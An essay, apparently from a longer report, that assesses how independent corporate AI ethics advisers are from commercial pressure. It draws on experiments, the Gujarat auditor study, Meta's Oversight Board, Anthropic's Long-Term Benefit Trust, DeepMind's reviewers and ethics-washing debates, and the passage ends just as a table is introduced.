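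Paying for advice seems to make people use it more. In three experiments reported in *Do We Listen to Advice Just Because We Paid for It?*, Gino (2008) found that participants gave significantly more weight to advice they had paid for than to equally good advice they got free. Gino attributed this to the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to use something because one has already spent money on it. The result needs independent support before anyone relies on it. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in four later papers, a finding Gino disputes.

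Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to frontier developers. A student who has given up part of a small payment for advice notices the loss, but an adviser's fee is negligible to a company that spends billions on computing. The participants also had no reason to prefer one answer to another, whereas OpenAI's executives had a reason to favor allowing erotica, since Altman had suggested that it would increase growth and revenue.

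A company could still borrow the method by having the responsible team write down, before a consultation, what it intends to do, how likely it thinks it is to change its mind, and why. Afterwards, the team would record its decision and give both documents to someone outside the company. If OpenAI had done this before the January meeting, outsiders would know whether the text-only limit was already part of the plan. For small, frequent choices, such as the wording of alerts, a company could also send a random half to its advisers and compare how much the plans changed in each half. Large decisions like adult mode come up too rarely for that, so the written plan is about the best evidence possible for them.

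## Independence from commercial pressure

Members of OpenAI's well-being council objected to adult mode even though the company had chosen them and could replace them. Whether other advisers would do the same depends partly on their character and partly on the terms of their appointment. Outsiders can inspect only the terms, and only sometimes. An adviser is independent to the extent that she can reach and state an unwelcome conclusion without losing money, access or her position.

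### Six things to check

Independence is easier to assess in parts, because a body can be well protected in one respect and exposed in another.

| Part | What to check | How a non-profit could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Who pays, how much of the adviser's income it is, and whether the payer can stop | One developer supplies most of its budget |
| Appointment and removal | Who chooses the members, and who can dismiss them and for what reasons | The developer approves every appointment |
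| Length of term | How long members serve, and who decides on renewal | Members serve one year at a time, at the developer's pleasure |
| Agenda | Whether the adviser can take up a question the company did not ask | Its contract covers only questions on the company's list |
| Access to information | Whether the adviser can ask for documents, staff and models, and who may refuse | It sees a summary that the product team wrote |
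| Freedom to publish | Whether the adviser can publish without approval, evidence included | It has signed a non-disclosure agreement |

A non-profit that is free to publish criticism can still lose corporate donations by doing so. The bioethicist Carl Elliott gives an example in *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001). In 2000, the Hastings Center, a non-profit bioethics institute, published a set of articles in its journal, some of them critical of how doctors prescribed antidepressants. Eli Lilly, which makes Prozac, then withdrew its annual donation to the centre.

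Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, ask for irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and published reasons. Their proposals are for an overseer with binding powers, but most would suit an adviser too. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, to have no other significant business with developers, to refuse any payment that depends on their findings, and to be neither owned nor governed by a developer. These conditions are easy to check, but a company that fixes this year's fee in advance, whatever the findings, can still decline to offer a contract next year.

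Unpaid advisers can still face commercial pressure, because they can lose an invitation to the next meeting, an early look at new models, or the prospect of a job. Sara Johansen's move from OpenAI's well-being council to its staff may have been good for users, but it also shows other advisers that the company hires from among them.

### The argument that a paid adviser cannot be independent

Many people think that an adviser on the company's payroll can't be independent, whatever else the contract provides. The argument can be set out like this:

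1. The company pays the adviser and can stop paying.
2. It is more likely to stop if the adviser reaches unwelcome conclusions.
3. The adviser knows this and wants the payments to continue.
4. People who would lose by a conclusion are less likely to reach it or state it, even when they are trying to be honest.
5. An adviser in that position is not independent.

Advisers' independence depends less on who pays them than on who can stop the payments. A company can give up that power by putting several years' funding into a trust that it cannot empty. US federal judges have a similar protection. The government pays them, but the Constitution forbids Congress to cut a judge's pay while the judge is in office, and judges often rule against the government.

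Companies sometimes drop critics, as Eli Lilly did. But dropping an adviser who has just given a public warning looks bad, which gives a well-known adviser some protection. An adviser whose warnings stay private has much less protection.

How much advisers want a developer's payments to continue depends on their other income. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a non-profit gets $2 million of its $2.5 million budget from one developer, and that a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that money from 10% to 40%. The report would cost the non-profit $600,000 on average, nearly a quarter of its budget. With the same increase in risk, a tenured professor who receives $20,000 a year from the developer would lose $6,000 on average and keep her salary. Neither is perfectly independent, but the professor could reasonably accept the loss, while the non-profit might have to dismiss staff.

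The argument therefore supports only the claim that a paid adviser becomes less independent as the company gains power to withdraw income she can't easily replace, a weaker conclusion than people usually draw from it. This claim still assumes that the prospect of losing income biases people's conclusions, and there is good experimental evidence for that.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must obtain an environmental audit every year, and they used to choose their own auditors and pay them directly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

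The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, while the other half went on hiring auditors as before. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Soon after the audit, technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

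The old system was largely a formality. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors had invented them to please their clients.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The difference held among auditors who worked under both systems at the same time, so the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest people. In response, plants cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reductions coming from the worst polluters.

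This is strong evidence that auditors who depend on a client will skew their findings in its favour. It is weaker evidence about the effect of payment alone, because the researchers changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee and the amount of checking at once. A central pool without repeat measurements might have achieved less.

Commercial pressure probably biases ethics advisers in the same direction as it did the Gujarat auditors, but the size of the effect may differ. It may be larger because bias in ethical advice is harder to catch. A technician can check an audit by measuring a chimney's particulate emissions again, but no measurement can check advice on whether a chatbot should flirt with adults. The effect may also be smaller, because most ethics advisers have public reputations and other jobs, while the Gujarat auditors made their living selling audits to plants that mainly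 wanted to pass.

The remedy is also harder to copy because Gujarat's plants had to have an audit. A developer that dislikes an adviser from a central pool can stop asking for advice, unless it has committed to several years of it or the law requires it to ask. Developers could pay a fixed levy to a fund that picks the advisers, but they would have to agree to this before they knew which of their products the advisers would dislike.

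AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the same complaint about AI auditing and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that judged a model too leniently would lose money. This seems a good incentive for harms that lead to claims for damages, but it does little for questions such as whether a product should encourage loneliness it could relieve, since few people will sue over that.

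### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

The cheapest remedy is disclosure, in which the company still pays the adviser but both make the payment public. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure with 147 students, using jars of coins.

Students acting as estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and estimated how much money it held, earning more for accurate answers. Other students acted as advisers, who could examine the jar closely and sent the estimator a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator's answer was high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

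| What the adviser earned more for | Average suggestion | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate answer | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high answer, estimator not told | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high answer, estimator told | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosing a conflict of interest made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict suggested values $4.00 higher when the estimator knew about it than when the estimator did not. Estimators who knew discounted the advice by only $2.67 more, so their estimates still rose. Their individual estimates were also the furthest from the true values, and they earned the least.

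Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and may also feel that exaggeration is fair once the listener has been warned. An ethicist who cares about her reputation would probably feel less free to exaggerate than an anonymous student in a coin-guessing experiment.

Another difference is that the developer receiving the advice already knows that it is paying the advisers. The public is in the estimators' position when it reads that an expert panel supports a new product. Readers who learn that the developer paid the panel know they should discount its support but, like the estimators, have little idea by how much.

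A rule that advisers must publish their fees could help mainly by changing which fees they accept. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and more of them turned it down when they expected to have to disclose it.

### Bioethicists and biotechnology companies

Bioethicists debated advisers' independence from commercial pressure a generation before AI companies began recruiting ethicists. In the late 1990s Geron, a California biotechnology company, was paying for university research on human embryonic stem cells, which scientists obtained by destroying early embryos. In 1998 it convened an ethics advisory board of five people, mostly scholars of religious ethics.

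The board published its view in the Hastings Center Report in 1999. It accepted the research on six conditions, including informed consent from the couples who donated embryos, no reproductive cloning, and a concern for global justice. These were real conditions, but the research was well under way by the time the board first met, so an outright refusal would have been awkward for everyone. The board's sponsor had also already chosen to fund the research.

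Elliott's objection applied to corporate ethics consultants generally, not only to those on one board. In *Pharma Buys a Conscience*, he warned that the public sees them as watchdogs when a company can use them as show dogs. On this view, an honest consultant is the most useful to the company, because it benefits from being associated with her honesty. Higher standards of personal integrity would not answer the objection and might strengthen it.

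The profession was more permissive. *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector*, published by Brody and colleagues in the Hastings Center Report in 2002, treated paid work for companies as acceptable and gave guidance on doing it properly, including on disclosure. Laurie Zoloth, who had served on Geron's board, co-wrote it. It made sense to include people who had done such work because they knew what the contracts looked like, but they also had an interest in what the guidance said. The coin-jar experiment, published three years later, gives some reason to think that guidance of this kind relied too much on disclosure.

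Companies would probably get less ethical advice if no one could accept payment for it, and some of that advice is useful. Elliott's objection applies most strongly to advice that the company publicizes, because a company that pays for an opinion and never mentions it in public gains no credibility from the adviser's name.

### Meta's Oversight Board

No technology company has built a more elaborate outside body than Meta's Oversight Board, though it rules on posts rather than AI models. Its protections against commercial pressure are uneven.

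Meta's Oversight Board gets its money through a trust from which Meta cannot take funds back. The Board has received more than $280 million from Meta, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running through 2028*. A founding Board member writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that Meta is still the trust's only contributor, and argues that an industry-wide fund would be more sustainable.

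Because Meta's gifts to the Board are irrevocable, it can't punish the Board for past decisions by taking back money already given, but it still decides how large the next gift will be. In spring 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and had told members it might stop funding the Board altogether after that. The Board's staff were expecting another round of layoffs. In May, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta would provide more money to keep the Board running through 2028. The Board therefore has about two years of financial security, more than most advisers have.

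The Board has become more independent in its appointments. Meta chose many of the first members, including the one who wrote for Just Security, but the Board now does its own recruiting. Under its charter, members may serve up to three three-year terms, and the trustees may not remove them over a decision about content.

The Board has much less control over its agenda. Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech in January 2025 without consulting it. A coalition of more than 250 advocates and fact-checkers then urged the members to resign together, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The members stayed on the Board. Platformer's sources also say that Meta has been referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. A company can weaken an overseer in this way without interfering with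 its rulings.

Meta also has a say in whom else the Board may work for. The Board wants to advise AI companies, and some have privately shown interest, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. That would require changes to the Board's legal documents, which Meta had not agreed to by April 2026. Meta has a legitimate concern, because Board members have spent years hearing confidential details of its systems and would be advising its competitors. But as long as Meta withholds its agreement, the Board can't take on these clients and become less dependent on Meta's money.

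The Board does seem free to publish. In April 2025 it sharply criticised the January changes, saying Meta had announced them hastily (Reuters, *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). In July 2026 it tested how ten AI models, including one of Meta's, handle political criticism, and Meta had no role in the research (Engadget, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, 2026). Two months later it warned Meta against replacing fact-checkers with notes written by users, a change Meta was testing in 16 Latin American countries (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). That same month, it called the company's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (quoted in an Engadget headline, Bell, 2026).

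A body that depends on Meta for all its money has kept criticising the company, even after hearing that the money might end. This is the best evidence against the claim that a paid body cannot be independent, but it is limited because outsiders cannot see the criticisms that members may have softened or dropped. It is also unclear whether Meta cut the funding because of the criticism. Platformer also mentions the cost of Meta's AI infrastructure and its shift towards automated moderation, and either could explain the cuts.

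On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board published an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). A summary in Sina Finance, *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), gives three of the letter's conditions for any oversight body: it must have diverse members, must not work in isolation, and must be independent of the companies it oversees. The Board is a good source because it has experienced most of the difficulties, but it also has an interest in the matter because it has been hoping to do such work itself. A body funded only by Meta would not meet a strict reading of the Board's own condition on independence.

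### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Besides electing members of Anthropic's board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust advises the company's leadership, and the same six parts apply to it.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust's arrangements insulate its five trustees from any financial interest in the company. That removes the most obvious pressure, because a trustee who owned shares would lose money by supporting a director who delayed a profitable model.

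Existing trustees choose new ones, but they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Trustees serve one-year terms, which Yoshino and Lemos count among the trust's faults. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the short terms were meant to have trustees frequently re-evaluated by their peers. They would be far more worrying if the company decided on renewal. Even so, a trustee who often annoys the chief executive comes up for renewal every year, and the other trustees decide after hearing the chief executive's opinion.

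The trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Anthropic may refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort that clearly outweighs the benefit. These exceptions are sensible as written, but their effect depends on how often Anthropic uses them, which it has not published.

The strongest doubts concern shareholders' power over Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that calls Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, yet notes that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the trust. An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos wrote that the trust's governing agreement was still not public and that few people understood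 shareholders' powers to override the trust.

Anthropic describes the shareholders' powers as a failsafe for an untested arrangement, and the supermajority needed to use them rises as the trust gains more power over the board. This reasoning has some merit, since a trust that nobody could correct might also go wrong. The directors the trust appointed now hold a majority on Anthropic's board, but no one has yet seen the trustees and the large investors disagree about a release. Until they do, outsiders have to judge the trust's independence by its terms, which they know mostly from Anthropic's own descriptions.

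### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

DeepMind set up its panel of Independent Reviewers in 2016, after the press revealed that a London hospital group, the Royal Free, had shared the records of about 1.6 million patients with the company. DeepMind was using the records for Streams, an app that warns doctors about acute kidney injury. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel, whose nine original members included the editor of The Lancet.

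DeepMind's reviewers had unusually good terms. They took no pay in the first year, published an annual report, and had a budget to commission their own experts. They spent some of the budget on a security audit of DeepMind's systems. The budget let them check some of what the company told them, which most ethics advisers cannot do.

Their first report appeared in July 2017, within days of a ruling by the UK's data-protection regulator that the Royal Free had broken the law in sharing the records. In their second, in 2018, the reviewers asked how far DeepMind's health business could stay separate from Alphabet, the parent company of DeepMind and Google, and warned that the business might gain excessive monopoly power.

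In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and its health review panel ended. The reviewers had just asked whether DeepMind Health could stay separate from its parent company, Google, which then absorbed it. DeepMind said a panel for a British health business did not suit a global one, which may be true. The timing doesn't show that Google wanted to be rid of its critics, because the reorganisation had its own commercial reasons. The reviewers were free to criticise the company, but they had no guarantee that their panel would continue.

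Schuett and colleagues worry that managers can disband an internal board at will, and this evidently applies to some external panels too. A fixed term of, say, five years, with funding already held in a trust, would have let the reviewers continue their work after the patient data moved to Google.

### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates films, games and apps for parents, has worked with OpenAI at least twice. In January 2024 the two announced a partnership to produce AI guidance for families and select family-friendly versions of ChatGPT. In January 2026 they merged their separate proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI, and campaigned together.

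Common Sense therefore had something to lose by criticising OpenAI. In October 2026 its Youth AI Safety Institute nevertheless called ChatGPT for Teens, a version of the chatbot for users aged 13 to 17, unsafe and an "unacceptable risk". Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that the testers checked whether the chatbot would alert parents if their child was in trouble, avoid acting like the child's friend, and help with learning rather than do the homework, as parents would expect from OpenAI's announcements. Robbie Torney, who directs the organisation's AI programmes, said the new version behaved much like the old one on all three.

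So a working relationship with OpenAI did not prevent Common Sense from reaching a damning verdict, though two circumstances helped. OpenAI had already released the product, so Common Sense could test it without permission and publish without breaking a promise. Parents' trust is also Common Sense's main asset, and approving a product that journalists could easily show to be unsafe would have put that trust at risk. An adviser who sees a product before launch, under a confidentiality agreement, has neither advantage.

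One harsh rating doesn't prove that the ties have no effect. Common Sense also reviews other companies' AI products, and a better test would compare how it rates partners and non-partners. Reviewers could score transcripts without knowing which company's chatbot produced them. If OpenAI's products scored about the same in the blind test as in the published ratings, there would be little reason to worry about the partnership.

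### Access and freedom to speak

Common Sense could speak freely because it did not need anything from OpenAI. Before a launch, the company has most of the information an ethics adviser would want, and it will share more with people who promise to keep it confidential.

Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing everything would help attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many details of a developer's safety and security work are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. But it also finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies draw much less on non-public information than audits in more established industries do. Advisers who want to know more often have to accept limits on what they can say.

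Whether an adviser with full access prevents more harm than one who relies on public information depends partly on how often the company acts on private warnings. In an invented example, the adviser with access spots 80% of seriously harmful features but can only warn the company in private, while the adviser without access spots 40% and can publish what she finds. Suppose the company acts on 60% of public warnings, because customers and regulators are watching, and on 20% of private ones. The adviser with access then prevents 16% of the harmful features and the one without prevents 24%. If the company acted on 40% of private warnings, the adviser with access would prevent 32%. The two advisers would prevent the same share if the company acted on 30% of private warnings.

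An adviser's promise of secrecy is worth making only if the company listens to her. However, she has to sign before she knows whether it will, and the public may never find out.

Better contracts could reduce the conflict. A company might list what is secret, such as security flaws and unannounced products, instead of declaring everything secret by default. The adviser could keep the right to publish her conclusion and to disclose that the company had withheld evidence from her or cut it from her text. Confidentiality could expire, perhaps at launch or after six months. The scholars who signed Anthropic's non-disclosure agreements could reasonably have asked for terms like these, though a single invited guest has little bargaining power. A professional body would have more if it negotiated standard terms for all its members.

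OpenAI could have offered its well-being council such terms without losing much. The council's objection to adult mode contained no trade secrets beyond the feature's existence, which Altman had already announced. If the members had been able to publish their objection in January, the public and OpenAI's investors could have read their reasons in full about two months before a newspaper reported them.

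## Ethics-washing and how to test for it

OpenAI said publicly in February 2026 that it was working closely with its well-being council, while the council's objection to adult mode was still private. The statement may well have been true, but a reader who did not know about the objection would have thought the company gave its advisers' opinions more weight than it had.

Some critics would call this ethics-washing, which means using the appearance of ethical review to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. The term is modelled on greenwashing, in which a company advertises environmental concern that it does not act on. People who make the charge rarely say what evidence would refute it, partly because they disagree about what the term means.

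### Does the charge require an intent to deceive?

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, traces the term "ethics-washing" to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner mainly objects that governments offer ethics as an easy alternative when they cannot or will not regulate a technology, which can happen without anyone lying. For example, the European Commission planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Wagner asks why it did not just call for those rights to apply to digital technology. People can go to court over a legal right but not over an ethical guideline with the same content.

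Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who served on the expert group that wrote those guidelines, does allege intent. Times Higher Education quotes him as telling university leaders that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. In an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for a large-scale investment strategy.

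Luciano Floridi, whom Google had appointed to its short-lived council, uses a definition closer to greenwashing. A company is at fault if it makes misleading claims or takes superficial measures to look more ethical than it is, and setting up a powerless or uncritical advisory group can be one such measure. Floridi treats the use of ethics to hold off legislation as a separate abuse, which he calls ethics lobbying, so most of what Metzinger describes would count as ethics lobbying instead.

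Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, associates ethics-washing with self-regulation and shallow appearances of ethical behaviour. She worries as much about the critics' reaction as about the companies, for reasons that bear on the case against advisory bodies, discussed below.

Intent is hard to prove without internal documents, and it may not be clear whose intent counts. The employee who proposes a council may want criticism, the communications staff may want a press release, and the chief executive may not have thought about it much. Outsiders can more easily check for a gap between what a company advertises and what it does. But if any gap counted as ethics-washing, the charge would also cover a company that took advice, acted on it in good faith and got a bad result.

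A definition between these two seems most useful. A company is ethics-washing if it takes public credit for ethical review that has little effect on its decisions, and keeps taking credit even though it is in a position to know that. This is true even if it never planned to deceive anyone. A company that consults advisers privately and ignores them may be behaving badly, but it isn't ethics-washing, because it hasn't taken public credit for their review. A company can be ethics-washing about one product and sincere about another.

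### Honest failure and rejected advice

Three hypothetical developers each launch a chatbot with a long memory after an ethics panel warns that lonely users may withdraw from their friends. The warning later proves correct in all three cases.

Only the first developer was ethics-washing, though the harm to users was the same in all three cases. It consulted its panel after booking the launch event, changed nothing and mentioned the panel in its press release. The second consulted its panel early and added the reminder to take breaks that the panel suggested, but it didn't work. The third decided that the memory would help people with dementia enough to justify the risk, and published the panel's objection beside its own reasons.

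The second developer made an honest mistake. Berjon uses the word "ethicswishing" for a related one, the belief that being committed to ethics makes technologists well equipped to act ethically. Technologists who believe this may set up a weak review process because they trust their own judgement. But once someone has shown them that the process does nothing, they can no longer advertise it in good faith.

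The third developer heard the advice and decided that something else outweighed it, as it was entitled to do. But any company can say this afterwards. In 2020 two ethicists from the European Commission's expert group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had not listened to its own experts when it wrote a policy paper on AI. The complaint alone does not show whether the Commission ignored its experts or disagreed with them. In a good reply to its advisers, a company would state their objection in terms they accept, name what outweighed it, and say what evidence would have changed the decision.

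A long run of rejections is stronger evidence that a company ignores its advisers than a single rejection, but only if the advice was good. Assuming the decisions are independent, a fair-minded company would reject ten objections in a row about 0.1% of the time if half of the panel's objections should be accepted, and about 11% of the time if only one in five should be. Anyone who uses such a record to argue that a company never listens therefore has to examine the objections first.

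### Do advisory bodies do more harm than good?

Some critics think that even a sincere advisory body is harmful, because it makes binding rules less likely. Their reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An advisory body leads the public and legislators to trust the company more.
2. The body cannot compel the company to act differently.
3. People who trust a company press less hard for laws that would bind it.
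4. Those laws would have protected people better than the advice does.
5. So advisory bodies do more harm than good.

Companies that publicise their panels presumably expect to gain trust, but they do not always gain it. Google's 2019 council reduced trust in the company within days, and newspapers got the phrase "sexy suicide coach" from OpenAI's well-being council. A panel probably raises trust mostly among people who read the announcement and hear nothing more about the panel.

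An advisory body by definition cannot compel a company to act, but the company may still take its advice. Axon, for example, kept facial recognition off its body cameras after its ethics board recommended this. When a panel improves a company's conduct, some of the extra trust the company gains is deserved, so critics who allege ethics-washing need to show that trust rises by more than the improvement in conduct justifies.

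Experiments concerning another industry give some support to the claim that trust weakens the demand for law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, so one developer's ethics panel would probably have a smaller effect. The experiments measured people's preferences, which are only one of many influences on legislators.

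In Europe, Metzinger's expert group shows how a company-friendly process can soften proposed rules. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies. An earlier draft of its guidelines contained "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Industry members pressed the group to delete the phrase, and neither it nor the word "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. Haggstrom and Metzinger had tried and failed to get some passages into the guidelines, and Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. Metzinger nevertheless called the final guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

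But the EU still passed a law after the guidelines. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring. The Act's preamble cites the guidelines, so they may have helped legislators agree. In the United States, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that it was forming its well-being council, the Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to explain how it protects children. The guidelines and the council could still have delayed government action, and delay can itself do great harm. Wagner points out that if a government will legislate only after voluntary commitments have failed, it won't act until companies have violated people's rights often and publicly.

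Whether a law would protect people better than the advice depends on how soon the law would come. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would prevent 100 units of harm a year and would take effect in three years. An advisory panel prevents 10 units a year until then, but delays the law by *d* years. The panel's net benefit is

10 × (3 + *d*) − 100 × *d* = 30 − 90*d*

which falls below zero if the delay is longer than four months. If the law were 20 years away, the panel would be worth having unless it delayed the law by more than two years. The critics' argument is therefore strongest when legislators are close to acting.

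A panel might also cause the law to pass sooner, which would make *d* negative. Advisers who can publish their objections give legislators evidence that they would otherwise lack. A panel bound to secrecy gives them none, while the company still benefits from the panel's reputation. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust secret panels, but a much weaker reason to distrust panels that publish.

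Critics can also go wrong by treating ethics itself as the problem, which Bietti calls ethics bashing. She traces it to three misunderstandings: that moral philosophy is a communications strategy, that it competes with political organising, and that it is ivory-tower talk about practical matters. A recent example is Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), which says that companies typically hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project and calls it naive to think that such companies have a legitimate interest in ethics.

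The suspicion about motives in the essay may often be justified, but a company with bad motives can still get good advice, and sometimes it has to follow it. Bietti replies that moral philosophy is a way to examine practices, including ethics boards and self-regulation. People who want laws instead of panels also need moral philosophy, because a legislature that regulates chatbot companions must first decide how much emotional dependence is acceptable and in whom. Bietti does not defend any particular kind of board, so a reader can accept her whole argument and still think that a given panel should close.

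### Why outside advice needs someone inside the company

A company can also ignore its own ethical commitments without anyone deciding to. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila, 2023) examines how this happens, using interviews with about 25 technology workers, most of whom had the job of bringing AI ethics into product development. The paper calls them ethics entrepreneurs because they had to persuade colleagues to adopt new practices and had little authority to require them.

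The workers described three main obstacles. Their companies organised work around product launches, so anyone who raised an ethical problem was asking colleagues to risk missing a launch date. Managers set numerical goals, and fairness and dignity are hard to quantify. Companies reorganised their teams so often that ethics workers lost the contacts and product knowledge they relied on. Raising a concern therefore became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

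As a result, the companies' policies, daily practices and results no longer matched. An executive could sincerely announce principles while the launch schedule kept anyone from applying them. The study is small, and people who do ethics work have some interest in blaming their employers when that work fails, so the study can't show how common the problem is. But it makes the obstacles easy to understand, and they would be worse for an outsider.

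If an outside panel advises a developer not to encourage emotional dependence, someone still has to decide which patterns of use count as dependence, get a limit on them into the launch requirements, and be present when an engineer asks for an exception. A panel that meets a few times a year cannot do this, and may not even hear that the team it advised no longer exists.

Outside advisers can help this person in return. An employee who tells a vice-president "the council objected unanimously" probably takes less risk than one who says "I object". This is possible only if the company lets its staff see the advice.

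### Departures from OpenAI in 2026

During 2026 OpenAI lost several people who might have brought outside advice into its decisions. In February, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

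Accounts differ on what OpenAI gave up. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* cites a job posting about technical research on making AI follow human intent, which is different from promoting a mission. 吕 (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, says that Achiam's new post took away his power to review products before launch. If so, the change removed a check on releases, but the article gives no source for this. In July, Achiam announced that he was leaving after nearly nine years. He said that he had no specific reason and that he could pursue the same mission outside a leading laboratory.

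Also in July, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). OpenAI denies that it closed its preparedness team at the end of that month. According to Constantin, though, nobody disputes that separate leaders are responsible for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, and that they all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

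The departure most relevant to ethical advice was that of Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics. She had been chief ethicist at Meta, joined OpenAI in August 2025 and left in July 2026 without a public announcement. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists her among departures from the safety and alignment teams, but she worked mainly on ethical approaches to building models, how people interact with AI and machine consciousness, according to the original report, the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. A person familiar with her role told the newspaper that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it had not replaced her.

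OpenAI replied that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams build it into their models. It did not say whether it still employed a dedicated ethicist. Bakalar declined to comment on leaving, but she had similarly told a recent conference that there "should never just be one person who serves as the moral centre" of a developer.

She was surely right, but a company can spread responsibility for ethics widely and also employ someone whose main job is ethics. The workers in the study by Ali and colleagues struggled even though ethics was their job. An engineer who has a launch to finish and many duties besides ethics will probably find it harder to insist on a delay.

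None of this proves that OpenAI was ethics-washing. No published report says that Bakalar left because the company ignored her, and a company that employed an ethicist mainly for show would probably have named a successor. But the departures make it less clear who receives outside advice. On mental health, it may be Sara Johansen, the former member of the well-being council. It is harder to say who would take up an outside philosopher's objection on another subject.

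### Six observable tests

An outsider usually can't see a company's motives or its internal meetings, but can look for six signs that it is using advice and not just displaying it:

- It asked before it made the decision.
- It put a defined question to the advisers.
- It gave them the evidence they needed to answer.
- It replied to their advice in writing.
- It left them free to publish their conclusions.
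- It made at least one costly change because of what they said.

Timing matters most among the first three, because advisers who hear about a decision afterwards can affect only its details. A defined question lets outsiders judge whether the answer was relevant and whether the company picked an easy part of the problem. For example, a company might ask how to word an age check instead of whether to offer erotica to adults, which is a much harder question for it to ask. The evidence should include unfavourable test results, since a panel that sees only the product team's slides will tend to share the team's assumptions.

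A written reply commits the company to reasons that people can compare with its later conduct. Freedom to publish protects the advisers if the reply is evasive. A change is evidence against ethics-washing only if the company gave up something it wanted, such as revenue, a feature or a launch date. Changes that require no such sacrifice can be very useful to users, but a company that cared only about appearances would make them too.

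The table applies the tests to the well-being council's advice on adult mode, the AlphaFold experts' advice on the 2020–21 release, and two pieces of advice from Axon's board.

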